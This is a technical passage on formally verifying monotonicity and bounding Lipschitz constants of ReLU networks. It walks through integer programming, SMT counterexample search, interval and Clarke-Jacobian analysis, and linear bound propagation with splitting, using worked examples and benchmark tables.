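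LipMIP then maximises the norm of the gradient over the region, which gives the exact local Lipschitz constant. The norm can be either the sum of absolute values or the largest absolute value, though each requires some additional binary variables. Minimising a single entry of the gradient instead would make the same encoding an exact monotonicity check for deeper networks.

When a ReLU's input is exactly 0, both integer programs allow the ReLU to be either on or off, which can produce a slope that the function does not have. For example, −ReLU(e) + ReLU(2e) equals ReLU(e), which never decreases. But at e = 0 the programs allow the first ReLU to be on and the second off, which gives a slope of −1. Jordan and Dimakis prove that their encoding is exact for networks in general position, a condition that rules out such coincidences and holds for all weight settings except a set of measure zero.

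LipMIP took 69 seconds on average for a network with three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs, trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Jordan and Dimakis think it is unlikely to scale to large image classifiers and recommend it partly as a reference for judging faster methods. They also used it to compare training schemes on a small synthetic problem, where penalizing squared weights gave a larger Lipschitz constant than training without any penalty, although one might expect the penalty to flatten the network.

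They also show that no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate the true Lipschitz constant to within a certain factor, assuming that satisfiability problems take exponential time in the worst case. This factor grows almost linearly with the size of the network. One pass of interval or linear bounds takes polynomial time, so on some networks its Lipschitz bound must be far too high, whatever transformers it uses.

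Later work has tried to obtain exact values with less computation. Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, compute an upper bound by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, and add a test that can confirm the bound is exact. They call these semidefinite programs intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first build a smaller network that behaves identically near the chosen input. The *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) gives lower and upper bounds, with conditions under which both equal the exact value. A recent review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), still presents LipMIP as the provably exact method for the two norms it covers.

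### Searching for a pair of applicants

Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, avoid derivatives altogether. They write down two copies of the network, one for each applicant, and ask a solver for inputs x and x′ with

xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ, all other features equal, and N(x) > N(x′).

The solver takes satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) formulas, which are logical formulas whose basic statements can be linear inequalities. Each ReLU becomes two implications. If its input is positive, the output equals the input, and otherwise the output is 0. The solver either finds a pair of inputs that violates monotonicity or proves monotonicity by showing that no such pair exists.

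This encoding works at any depth and at kinks. An integer program with two copies can also restrict education to whole years, so a dip between 12 and 13 years no longer counts as a violation. But two copies have twice as many ReLUs, which squares the number of possible on/off patterns. On Auto MPG, a data set for predicting the fuel economy of cars, finding the pair with the largest violation for one feature took 48.29 minutes. Deciding whether any violating pair exists is easier, but Sivaraman and colleagues still fix one input and search only for the other, which takes a few seconds.

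They use this smaller search to correct predictions. The upper envelope of a score assigns each applicant the highest score that the network gives to anyone with the same or less education and otherwise identical features. Suppose the scores at 10, 12 and 14 years of education are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. The upper envelope raises the score at 14 years to 0.7. The lower envelope takes the lowest score at the same or a higher level of education, so it reduces the score at 12 years to 0.6. The upper envelope never decreases as education increases, because an applicant with more education has a larger set of scores to take the maximum from. With several monotone features, the solver must search all of them jointly, because correcting each feature separately and taking the largest result does not guarantee a monotone score.

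In the unmodified networks, up to half of the Auto MPG examples had a counterexample, and the share reached 98% in the worst case across four data sets. The envelope hardly affected accuracy. The mean squared error on Auto MPG was 9.33 without it and between 9.19 and 9.63 with it, depending on the features, while results varied by about 3 across train–test splits. Accuracy stayed at 85% on Heart Disease and 84% on Adult.

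Counterexamples can also serve as training data. For each training example, the solver finds the worst violations above and below it. In regression tasks, the example and its counterexamples are relabeled with the average of their predictions. In classification, the counterexamples get the example's label. Training on these points reduced the number of counterexamples on test data by 62% on average. For Boston Housing, with crime rate as the monotone feature, it also lowered the error from 14.37 to 11.66, and adding the envelope lowered it to 11.07.

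The monotonicity guarantee comes from the envelope, not from retraining alone, and it covers only the corrected scores. The network itself remains as non-monotone as before. A bank that uses the envelope must also call a solver for every applicant, and the calls take longer as the network grows.

### Putting the question to current verifiers

Wurm names three families of complete verifiers: SMT solvers, mixed integer programming, and branch and bound with propagated bounds. An annual competition compares them, mostly on questions about a network's outputs. He argues that these tools can decide monotonicity without being modified if a front end translates the question.

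One such translation uses a box as its input region. Let t, between 0 and 1, be the extra education. The first copy of the network takes e as input, and the second takes 1 − ReLU(1 − e − t), which is e + t capped at 1. A final layer subtracts the first score from the second. The verifier must prove that this difference is never negative, which is an ordinary interval query about one larger network.

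The query is awkward for methods based on bounds. At t = 0 the two copies receive the same input, so the smallest difference is exactly 0 for every increasing network, however steeply its score rises. Any looseness in the lower bound therefore makes it negative. Splitting helps little near t = 0 unless the bounds become exact there. The bank could allow a small tolerance, say a drop of 0.001, or it could check the derivative instead. If the smallest slope is 0.14, a lower bound that is too low by 0.1 still proves monotonicity. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe checks the derivative.

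### What a counterexample is worth

Interval analysis may return an inconclusive range such as [−1, 2], but a complete solver can return a specific applicant whose score appears to drop. Rerunning the network on that applicant's data shows whether the drop is real or a false alarm at a kink.

Such applicants can be hard to find by other means. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* gives an example from COMPAS, where predicted risk should rise with each of four counts of earlier offences. The researchers started from one person's record and varied each count alone, which revealed no violation. The solver then changed several counts together and found a person with fewer earlier offences and a higher predicted risk. Random sampling can also miss the worst case. In the experiment with 1s and 7s, the steepest of 1,000 sampled gradients was on average 42% below the exact maximum that Jordan and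 Dimakis computed.

An unrestricted search can return a counterexample involving a person who could not exist, which is partly why Sivaraman and colleagues start from training examples. The bank can instead add constraints that exclude impossible combinations of features. This is safe with two copies of the network, even if the remaining region has gaps.

The size of a network is not enough to predict how long an exact solver will take. LipMIP averaged 69 seconds, with a standard deviation of 70, across networks and regions of identical size. It can be stopped early, but on synthetic data it needed 51 of its 60 seconds to get within 10% of the exact value. If a solver runs out of time before it finds a violation or completes the proof, the bank gets only bounds, as it would from an abstraction.

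## How do intervals bound a derivative, including where ReLU has none?

Interval analysis can bound a derivative in a few passes through the network, without a solver. For every quantity, it tracks one interval that contains all possible values and another that contains all possible slopes with respect to a chosen input. In *A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians*, Laurel, Yang and colleagues (2022) call this pair a dual interval. The name comes from dual numbers, which combine a value with a derivative and are the usual way to implement forward-mode automatic differentiation.

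### Rules for values and slopes

Suppose one quantity has values in V and slopes in S, and another has values in W and slopes in T. The rules are those of ordinary calculus, with intervals in place of numbers:

| Operation | Values of the result | Slopes of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | V + W | S + T |
| Product | V·W | V·T + S·W |
| Activation g | g(V) | g′(V)·S |

Here g′(V) is an interval that contains every slope of g on V. At the start of a pass, the chosen input has slope [1, 1] and the other inputs have slope [0, 0]. Weights and biases are constants, so their slopes are [0, 0] too.

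Take the score e(1 − 2d), with education e from 0 to 1 and debt d from 0 to 0.4. For a pass in education, the first factor has values [0, 1] and slope [1, 1], while the second has values [0.2, 1] and slope [0, 0]. The product rule gives

[0, 1]·[0, 0] + [1, 1]·[0.2, 1] = [0.2, 1],

so the score rises with education throughout this region.

A dual interval consists of four numbers, however large the network is. Multiplying two of them takes twelve ordinary multiplications and a few additions.

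Researchers in interval analysis were running automatic differentiation on intervals by the 1990s, before the technique was used on neural networks. Programs for global optimisation used the results to discard boxes in which the gradient could not be zero. Branches, such as the one in a ReLU, make a program harder to differentiate, and Beck and Fischer wrote about this "if-problem" in 1994.

### A network with an undecided ReLU

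Consider the function

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

with x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [0.5, 1.5]. It has two inputs, so the full Jacobian takes two passes, though the values are the same in both:

| Quantity | Values | Slope in x₁ | Slope in x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = x₁ + x₂ | [0.5, 2.5] | 1 | 1 |
| v = x₁ − x₂ | [−1.5, 0.5] | 1 | −1 |
| ReLU(u) | [0.5, 2.5] | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(v) | [0, 0.5] | [0, 1] | [−1, 0] |
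| f | [0.5, 5] | [1, 2] | [2, 3] |

The input of the first ReLU is positive everywhere in the box, so this ReLU leaves the slope unchanged. Because v can have either sign, the slope of the second ReLU is 0 for some inputs and 1 for others, so the analysis multiplies the incoming slope by [0, 1]. Both slopes of f are still positive, so f is increasing in x₁ and in x₂.

The proof also improves the bounds on the output. An increasing function is smallest where all its inputs are smallest and largest where they are all largest, so f lies between f(0, 0.5) = 1 and f(1, 1.5) = 5. The interval pass alone gave a lower limit of 0.5.

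### The Clarke Jacobian

The calculation used [0, 1] as the slope of an undecided ReLU. This interval must also cover the inputs with v = 0, where ReLU has no derivative. The Clarke Jacobian defines the slope there. For a function f, the Clarke Jacobian ∂f(x) is the convex hull (the set of all weighted averages) of the limits of f's Jacobians along sequences of points that approach x and at which f is differentiable. For ReLU at 0, sequences from the left give 0 and sequences from the right give 1, so the Clarke Jacobian is [0, 1]. Where a function is continuously differentiable, the set contains only the ordinary Jacobian.

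The definition works for every Lipschitz continuous function. Rademacher's theorem guarantees that such a function is differentiable almost everywhere, so there are always nearby points with derivatives from which to take limits.

In the two-input example, the Jacobian is (2, 2) where v is negative and (1, 3) where v is positive. On the line v = 0, the Clarke Jacobian is the segment between these two points. Each interval in the last row of the table is as tight as possible, but together they describe a square, which also contains (2, 3), a pair of slopes that f doesn't have anywhere. If each input changes by at most 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.4, because the two slopes always add up to 4, but the intervals only give a bound of 0.5. Interval analysts call this loss of precision the wrapping effect.

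*A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians* warns in an appendix that differentiating in one input while holding the others fixed can give a smaller set than the Clarke Jacobian. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁) is 0 everywhere on the line x₂ = 0, so its slope in x₁ there is 0. But arbitrarily close to the origin, its slope in x₁ is 1 at some points and −1 at others, and the Clarke Jacobian at the origin includes both slopes.

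Other branches need more care than ReLU. Laurel and colleagues allow programs of the form "if f₀ > c then f₁ else f₂". If the interval for f₀ lies on one side of c, they use the slopes of the corresponding branch. Otherwise, they use the smallest interval that contains the slopes of both branches. This is valid only if f₁ and f₂ agree wherever f₀ = c. For example, a program that returns 1 for positive inputs and 0 for all others has slope 0 in both branches but jumps at 0. No algorithm can check this agreement for every program in their language, so the programmer has to guarantee it. ReLU, absolute value, maximum and minimum satisfy the condition.

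### From slopes back to monotonicity

The ordinary mean value theorem can fail when a function has a kink. Between −1 and 1, ReLU rises from 0 to 1, so its average slope is 0.5, but its derivative is never 0.5. The Clarke Jacobian at 0 is the convex hull of the derivative's two limits there, rather than just the limits themselves, so that it includes slopes like 0.5.

Lebourg proved the general version in 1975. If f is Lipschitz continuous around the segment from x to x′ = x + t·eᵢ, there is a point z on the segment and an element g of ∂f(z) with

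f(x′) − f(x) = t·gᵢ.

If the interval for feature i contains every such gᵢ and its lower limit is at least 0, the score cannot fall. The bank's proof therefore still works, provided the analysis covers the Clarke Jacobian at every point of the box.

If a function is non-decreasing on a box, its Clarke derivative can include negative values only at the edge of the box. For example, |e| rises as e goes from 0 to 1, but its Clarke derivative at 0 is [−1, 1] because the definition also uses points just outside the box. This can happen when features are rescaled to start at exactly 0. Since the function is continuous, non-negative slopes at all interior points are enough to prove monotonicity, but a tool that bounds the derivative over the whole closed box at once will not find this proof.

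### When the rules give too many slopes

For a composition f(x) = g(h(x)), the ordinary chain rule multiplies the Jacobians of g and h. Clarke's chain rule collects all such products and takes their convex hull:

∂f(x) ⊆ hull{α·ζ : α ∈ ∂g(h(x)), ζ ∈ ∂h(x)} (for a scalar g).

The rule is an inclusion, so the right-hand side can contain slopes that f does not have. The rules for sums and products are inclusions too. This is safe for a proof because no slope of f is left out, but the extra slopes can reduce precision even at a single point.

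The simplest example is a complicated way to write the identity function:

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

Its slope is 1 everywhere. At x = 0, the rules assign [0, 1] to the slope of each ReLU, and the inner minus sign turns the subtraction into an addition:

[0, 1] − (−1)·[0, 1] = [0, 2].

The upper limit of 2 would require both ReLUs to have slope 1 at once, but only one is active at any input other than 0. The interval [0, 2] is still enough to prove that the function never decreases, though not that it strictly increases or that its slope stays below 1.5. Splitting the input into smaller boxes doesn't help, because at least one of them always contains 0.

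At 0, where ReLU has no derivative, automatic differentiation software computes a single number instead of a set. PyTorch and TensorFlow use 0 as ReLU's slope there, so for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, they return 0 − (−1)·0 = 0 instead of 1. Using 0.5 would give the correct slope for this formula, but not for ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x), which also equals x and would get slope 0.75.

This matters when a bank tests slopes with ordinary software. If a program computes x/2 as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x/2, the software reports a slope of −0.5 at 0, so the function appears to violate monotonicity even though it always rises.

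In *A domain-theoretic framework for robustness analysis of neural networks*, Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2023) work out when such losses disappear. They use domain theory, a branch of mathematics that orders approximations by how much information they contain. Here, a smaller box of slopes contains more information than a larger one around it, and a derivative is the limit of ever better approximations. They use Edalat's derivative of this kind, which coincides with Clarke's for Lipschitz functions.

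Their example of lost precision is a network in which two ReLUs cancel, so that the output is always 0. At the kink, the chain rule gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1], which is too wide to prove that the output never falls or that it never rises. But Zhou and colleagues prove that this loss at single points does not occur in differentiable networks or in ReLU networks in general position, a condition that rules out such coincidences. For these networks, their algorithm can compute the local Lipschitz constant to any desired accuracy by repeatedly halving boxes. They say that their method gives guaranteed results but does not scale to large networks.

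### DeepJ and perturbed images

Laurel and colleagues implemented dual intervals in a tool called DeepJ and proved it sound. Their theorem covers any function f built from sums, products, quotients, smooth functions and permitted branches. For every point x in a box B, the Clarke Jacobian ∂f(x) lies inside the interval matrix that the analysis computes for B.

The proof is by induction on the structure of the program. Constants and inputs have known slopes. For a product f₁·f₂, suppose the intervals for both factors are correct. Clarke's product rule places the slopes of f₁·f₂ within f₁(x)·∂f₂(x) + f₂(x)·∂f₁(x), and the interval product rule gives an interval that contains every value of this expression. The proof for the other operations is similar. To bound the Lipschitz constant, DeepJ replaces each interval in the Jacobian with its largest absolute value and takes the largest row sum.

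As in forward-mode differentiation, each input needs its own pass. A bank that wants to check only education and income needs two. But an image from CIFAR10, a data set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 input values. Laurel and colleagues therefore study changes to the whole image that depend on one or two parameters. They put the perturbation in front of the network and differentiate with respect to its parameters:

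- **Haze** replaces each pixel x, on a scale from 0 to 1, with (1 − α)x + α.
- **Contrast** replaces it with (x − 0.5α)/(1 − α), clipped to the range from 0 to 1.
- **Rotation** turns the image by an angle θ and interpolates between neighbouring pixels.

Intervals can lose precision even on a single pixel. If a pixel has brightness 0.95 and the contrast parameter α ranges from 0 to 0.1, the new brightness reaches 1 only at α = 0.1, and before that its slope lies between 0.45 and 0.56. But interval division ignores that α appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it gives values up to 1.05 and slopes in [0.4, 0.62]. Because 1.05 exceeds 1, the analysis has to allow for clipping across the whole range of α, which widens the slope interval to [0, 0.62].

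The experiments used three ReLU networks for CIFAR10 and three for MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits. The largest had more than 62,000 neurons and classified 79.6% of the CIFAR10 test images correctly. On a 14-core processor, DeepJ analysed 100 images on this network in a median of about 15 seconds for haze or contrast and 84 seconds for rotation. Analysing haze and rotation together took about 50 seconds for ten images. A version of DeepJ that also accounts for rounding errors gave almost identical bounds but took up to 4.1 times as long.

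For comparison, Laurel and colleagues multiplied the perturbation's local Lipschitz constant by a global one for the network, computed from the size of each layer's weights. DeepJ's bounds were always lower, often by several orders of magnitude, but they could still be enormous. For rotation on the largest CIFAR10 network, the plotted bounds are roughly a billion or more per radian. Such a bound would allow a rotation of a thousandth of a radian to change an output by a million, so we learn little from it about how the network behaves.

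A second experiment, closer to monotonicity, used DeepJ to look for ranges of each parameter in which the slope of the correct class's score is never 0, so that the score either rises or falls throughout. Each candidate range was divided into 25 pieces, and the widths of the pieces where the slope had a definite sign were added up. The table gives the best total for each network, averaged over 100 images, with rotation in radians.

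| Data set and perturbation | Fully connected, 7 layers | Medium convolutional, 4 layers | Large convolutional, 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, haze | 0.00097 | 0.0078 | 0.00013 |
| MNIST, contrast | 0.0020 | 0.018 | 0.00076 |
| MNIST, rotation | 0.000067 | 0.0013 | 0.000019 |
| CIFAR10, haze | 0.000062 | 0.0042 | 0.0000044 |
| CIFAR10, contrast | 0.000075 | 0.0040 | 0.0000047 |
| CIFAR10, rotation | 0.00000036 | 0.000044 | 0.000000023 |

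Haze of strength α changes a pixel by at most α, and brightness levels in an 8-bit image are 1/255, or about 0.004, apart. The proofs therefore cover about one brightness level of haze on the medium CIFAR10 network and about 1/900 of a level on the large one, which is far less than an 8-bit image can represent.

### Why the bounds widen with depth

The medium network did best in every row and has the fewest layers, but it also differs from the others in size and design. To isolate the effect of depth, Laurel and colleagues trained seven fully connected MNIST networks with 3 to 9 layers and 30 neurons per hidden layer. The ranges with a definite sign shrank as depth increased for all three perturbations.

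A small made-up network explains the trend. Every layer has two ReLU neurons. The first receives the sum of the previous two outputs and the second receives their difference, with biases that leave every ReLU undecided. In the first layer, both neurons receive slope 1 from the chosen input, and the undecided ReLUs turn it into [0, 1]. From then on, each layer adds and subtracts the intervals of the layer before:

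| Layer | Slope of first neuron | Slope of second neuron | Width of each interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 1 |
| 2 | [0, 2] | [−1, 1] | 2 |
| 3 | [−1, 3] | [−1, 3] | 4 |
| 4 | [−2, 6] | [−4, 4] | 8 |

Multiplying the later intervals by [0, 1] doesn't change them, because they all contain 0 already. Addition and subtraction double the interval width at every layer, so it reaches 512 after ten layers.

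Much of this width comes from combinations of slopes that cannot occur together. The upper limit of 3 in the third layer is the sum of a slope of 2 from the first neuron of layer 2 and a slope of 1 from the second. The slope of 2 requires both ReLUs in layer 1 to be on, but the slope of 1 requires one of them to be off, so no input can produce both. The true slope never exceeds 2.

The intervals for the values widen in the same way, which loosens the derivative bounds further. A wider input interval is more likely to contain 0, so more ReLUs in later layers become undecided, and each contributes its own factor of [0, 1]. Smooth activations have a similar problem. If the input of a tanh neuron can lie anywhere between −3 and 3, its slope can be anything from 0.01 to 1.

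Splitting the box into smaller ones narrows the starting intervals, and DeepJ's bounds fall when it divides the parameter range. But each smaller box goes through the same rules, which don't account for two slopes depending on the same ReLU.

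## How do linear bounds and splitting handle larger networks?

Linear bound propagation keeps an approximate record of how each quantity depends on the inputs, which interval analysis does not. It encloses each activation between two straight lines and combines the lines into a linear function of the network's inputs. Terms with opposite signs can cancel in this function before the method computes its minimum and maximum over the box.

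### Working back from the output

For the earlier function f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [0.5, 1.5], intervals gave [0.5, 5], but the true range is [1, 5]. Only the second ReLU is undecided, because its input v = x₁ − x₂ ranges from −1.5 to 0.5.

If the input p of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, two lines enclose the output:

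α·p ≤ ReLU(p) ≤ u·(p − l)/(u − l).

The upper line connects the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and here it is 0.25v + 0.375. The lower line passes through the origin with any slope α from 0 to 1. To get a lower bound on f, we replace the second ReLU with its upper line, because f subtracts it:

f ≥ 2(x₁ + x₂) − 0.25(x₁ − x₂) − 0.375 = 1.75x₁ + 2.25x₂ − 0.375.

This is smallest at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.5, where it equals 0.75. For the upper bound, we use the lower line. Setting α = 0 gives a bound of 5, which is exact, while α = 1 gives 5.5. Verifiers can therefore tighten their bounds by searching for good values of α.

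In a deeper network, the verifier repeats this replacement for each layer, starting at the output. The sign of each coefficient determines which of the two lines to use, and affine layers only multiply the coefficients by weights. The lines for a hidden ReLU depend on bounds on its input, which the verifier finds by treating that input as the output of a smaller network. According to Li and colleagues, one such backward pass takes about as long as an ordinary gradient computation.

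### Adding the derivative to the graph

Shi, Wang and colleagues, in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, extend this method to derivatives. They append the reverse pass of automatic differentiation to the network's graph and bound the enlarged graph as if it were one larger network. For a network with n layers and weight matrices W₁ to Wₙ, the reverse pass computes

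Jₙ = Wₙ and Jᵢ = Jᵢ₊₁ · Δᵢ · Wᵢ.

Here Jᵢ is the derivative of the output with respect to the values that enter layer i, and the diagonal matrix Δᵢ holds the slopes of that layer's ReLUs. The last result, J₁, is the Jacobian.

The weights are constants, so the only new nonlinear step is the product J·d at each ReLU, where J is the derivative arriving from later layers and d is the ReLU's own slope. If the ReLU is always on or always off, d is 1 or 0 and the product is already linear in J. Otherwise d can be anywhere in [0, 1]. The product then lies between 0 and J if J is positive, and between J and 0 if J is negative. In both cases,

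min(J, 0) ≤ J·d ≤ max(J, 0).

The right-hand side is ReLU(J), and the left-hand side is −ReLU(−J). If J lies between L and U, with L negative and U positive, a straight line bounds each side:

L·(U − J)/(U − L) ≤ J·d ≤ U·(J − L)/(U − L).

For L = −1 and U = 3, the lines are 0.25J − 0.75 and 0.75J + 0.75. If J cannot change sign, the two curves are already straight, so they need no approximation.

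Shi and colleagues prove that no other straight lines are tighter. Any line above max(J, 0) must be at least 0 at J = L and at least U at J = U, so it cannot pass below the segment joining (L, 0) and (U, U). The same argument works for the lower line. Unlike the bounds for an ordinary ReLU, these bounds have no slope α to choose.

To see what the sloping lines gain, consider again the small network in which each layer adds and subtracts the previous two outputs. Keep only its first two layers, with all four ReLUs undecided, and let the output y be the sum of the second pair. With slopes d₁ and d₂ in the first layer and d₃ and d₄ in the second, the chain rule gives

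dy/dx = d₁(d₃ + d₄) + d₂(d₃ − d₄).

This never exceeds 2, but intervals give 3 because they let d₄ be 1 in the first bracket and 0 in the second. With linear bounds, the first product is at most d₃ + d₄, because that sum cannot be negative. The second is at most 0.5(d₃ − d₄) + 0.5, because the difference lies between −1 and 1. Adding the two gives

dy/dx ≤ 1.5d₃ + 0.5d₄ + 0.5 ≤ 2.5.

The variable d₄ now has a single coefficient, so it can no longer take two values at once, and the error falls from 1 to 0.5.

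Bounding a Lipschitz constant requires one more step in the graph, which sums the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries. Here too, a line connecting the endpoints bounds each absolute value from above. For an entry J between −1 and 3, |J| is at most 0.5J + 1.5.

Other activations only change the range of d. Suppose a tanh neuron's slope d lies between 0.5 and 1, and J lies between −1 and 1. The product J·d then lies between 0.75J − 0.25 and 0.75J + 0.25, a gap of 0.5. For an undecided ReLU with the same J, the gap is 1.

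The lines express J·d in terms of J, but they do not relate d to the network's input. In a ReLU network, the backward pass therefore ends at the constant output weights instead of at a linear function of x. The input region affects the result only by determining which ReLUs are undecided.

### RecurJac as the case with flat lines

Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, had earlier bounded Jacobians with a recursive algorithm. It also works back from the output. When the sign of J is known, the algorithm sets d to whichever end of its range gives the worst case. It can then merge that neuron's weights with those of the neighbouring layer and continue with a shallower network. When J can have either sign, the algorithm uses only its limits, which for an undecided ReLU means

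L ≤ J·d ≤ U.

These bounds do not depend on J, so they are flat lines. Averaged over the range of J, the gap between them is twice the gap between the sloping lines. Shi and colleagues prove that their method without splitting reproduces RecurJac's bounds exactly if it uses flat lines wherever J can change sign and starts from the same ranges for the slopes d. In the small network above, the flat line replaces the second product with 1, so the upper limit is 3 again. When J can change sign, RecurJac also uses flat lines for most ReLUs that are always on, although J·d then equals J.

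RecurJac covers any continuous activation that is differentiable almost everywhere and whose slope stays between 0 and some constant. Zhang and colleagues list ReLU, leaky ReLU, ELU, hard sigmoid, sigmoid, tanh and arctan as examples. GELU, which is common in language models, doesn't meet this condition because its slope is slightly negative for some inputs. RecurJac's predecessor, Fast-Lip, handled only ReLU.

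Max-pooling, which returns the largest of several values, fits after a conversion:

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b).

The last two terms are the same complicated way to write the identity function as before, so the conversion itself can loosen the bounds if b can have either sign. It doesn't loosen them when pooling follows a ReLU layer, because b is then never negative.

For a CIFAR10 network with ten layers of up to 2,048 neurons, RecurJac took 10.5 seconds per Lipschitz constant on one processor core, compared with 2.4 seconds for its predecessor. A version that starts from the inputs instead of the output sometimes gave slightly tighter bounds, but its two variants took one hour and five hours because they have to repeat the calculation for thousands of pixels instead of ten classes.

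One experiment in *RecurJac* comes close to a monotonicity check. Zhang and colleagues trained leaky-ReLU networks with 2 to 10 layers on handwritten digits. For 500 images of the digit 1, they looked for the largest region around the image in which at least one entry of the gradient of the score for "1" keeps its sign. In such a region, the score is monotone in at least one pixel and so has no stationary point there. For the two-layer network the region was the entire input space, and it shrank steadily as they added layers.

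Zhang and colleagues also used the bounds to certify robustness. If the correct class leads another by a margin m, and the difference between the two scores has Lipschitz constant K over the whole region of possible input changes, no input change smaller than m/K can reverse their order. A smaller region usually has a smaller constant, so they divided the radius into 30 steps and added up the possible change in the score difference over each step. On a four-layer network trained to resist attacks, they certified an average input change of 0.074 per pixel against the runner-up class, compared with 0.042 for Fast-Lip.

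### Splitting removes impossible combinations

Better lines cannot repair every loose bound. Consider

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − 0.5·ReLU(x + 2) + 1 for x in [−1, 1].

The first two terms add up to x. The third ReLU is always on, so f(x) = x − 0.5(x + 2) + 1 = x/2, and the slope is 0.5 everywhere. With d₁ and d₂ for the slopes of the first two ReLUs, the derivative program computes

f′ = d₁ + d₂ − 0.5.

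Both slopes can be anywhere in [0, 1], so the bound is [−0.5, 1.5] and the verifier cannot prove that f increases. The sloping lines do not tighten this bound, because each J is a fixed weight and the bounds on each product are already exact. The looseness comes from treating d₁ and d₂ as independent.

Splitting the box at 0 solves the problem. For x in [−1, 0], d₁ is 0 and d₂ is 1, and for x in [0, 1] they swap, so the slope of f is exactly 0.5 on both sides. At the shared endpoint, the Clarke rules still allow [0, 1] for both d₁ and d₂, but the proof doesn't need that point because f is continuous.

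This split works because the midpoint of [−1, 1] happens to be 0. If the region were [−1, 1.1], a verifier that always cuts boxes in half would never cut exactly at 0. One piece would always contain 0 in its interior, and its bound would stay at [−0.5, 1.5] however small the piece became. After 20 cuts, that piece would be about two millionths wide, so the verifier would at least have proved that f never drops by more than one millionth.

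The alternative is to split on the activation. The verifier picks an undecided ReLU and considers the cases d = 0 and d = 1 separately. Shi and colleagues split this way and leave the ranges of the other neurons unchanged. In the example, splitting both ReLUs like this gives four cases, with slopes −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so the overall range stays the same. The cases with slopes −0.5 and 1.5 are impossible, because x and −x would both have to be negative in the first and both positive in the second. To discard them, a verifier has to use the condition that defines each case, for instance by recomputing the other neurons' ranges. Li and colleagues describe an extension, β-CROWN, that handles such conditions with Lagrange multipliers, which are additional variables that the verifier adjusts to tighten the bound.

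### Which neuron to split

A network can have thousands of undecided ReLUs, and the order of splitting affects how fast the bounds improve. Shi and colleagues estimate the benefit of each split from the area between the two sloping lines, since the lines are no longer needed once d is fixed. At J = L the lines are −L apart and at J = U they are U apart, so the area is

½(U − L)².

They score each neuron by multiplying this area by the product's coefficient in the current bound, which measures how much an error at that neuron affects the result. They then split the neuron with the highest score. Each round splits the cases with the loosest bounds, until time runs out or no undecided ReLU remains. The final answer is the loosest bound among the remaining cases.

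The formula gives every ReLU in the last hidden layer a score of 0, even an undecided one, because J is a fixed weight there and so U equals L. Both undecided ReLUs in the example above are in that layer, so the score provides no basis for splitting either of them.

### The gap around zero

Shi and colleagues split a ReLU into two cases, one for inputs to the ReLU up to −ε and the other for inputs from ε upward, where ε is a tiny number such as 10⁻⁹. Neither case formally includes the values in between.

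This gap does not weaken the proof as long as the other neurons keep their old ranges. The bound for the second case assumes only that d = 1 and that every other neuron stays within a range that is valid for the whole region, so it also holds when the ReLU's input is positive but smaller than ε. The bound for the first case covers small negative inputs in the same way. At 0, the Clarke Jacobian consists of limits of the Jacobians at nearby points and averages of those limits, so the two bounds together cover it.

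The gap could matter if a verifier recomputed the other ranges after the split. Take

g(x) = x − 3·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(x − 10⁻¹⁰).

The slope of g is 1 everywhere except between 0 and 10⁻¹⁰, where it is −2. Both ReLUs are off below −10⁻⁹ and on above 10⁻⁹, so a verifier that checks only these two cases would find a slope of 1 in both and wrongly declare g increasing. Here g drops by only 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the gap can cover a much larger part of the network's input region because ε applies to the ReLU's input, not the network's. If a neuron computes ReLU(10⁻⁹·x) for x between −1 and 1, the gap contains nearly the whole region. A verifier that recomputes ranges should therefore cut at exactly 0, so that the two cases cover every input.

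### Lipschitz bounds on small networks

Shi and colleagues compared their method with four others. LipMIP is the exact integer program by Jordan and Dimakis, LipSDP uses semidefinite programming, LipBaB combines interval bounds with splitting, and RecurJac uses the flat lines. They also included the simplest bound, which multiplies the norms of the layers' weight matrices. The table gives Lipschitz bounds for synthetic data with 16 inputs and networks with 32 neurons per hidden layer. Every value is a valid upper bound, so lower is better.

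| Method | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 29.25 | 36.99 | 180.87 |
| LipMIP | 15.42 (7 s) | 12.32 (382 s) | 18,938 (stopped at 1,000 s) |
| LipSDP | 25.88 (10 s) | 24.57 (29 s) | 49.00 (1,827 s) |
| LipBaB | 15.42 (6 s) | 13.74 (60 s) | 963.83 (61 s) |
| RecurJac | 15.45 (17 s) | 13.95 (24 s) | 195.16 (42 s) |
| Linear bounds | 16.00 (2 s) | 13.24 (9 s) | 35.64 (22 s) |
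| Linear bounds and splitting | 15.42 (5 s) | 12.36 (16 s) | 30.32 (60 s) |

On the four-layer network, splitting came within 0.4% of the exact value in 16 seconds, while LipMIP took more than six minutes. On the eight-layer network, LipMIP timed out, and its provisional bound was a hundred times worse than the product of norms. The exact value for that network is unknown, so the error in the 30.32 figure is unknown too. RecurJac was slightly better than unsplit linear bounds on the two-layer network but more than five times worse on the eight-layer one.

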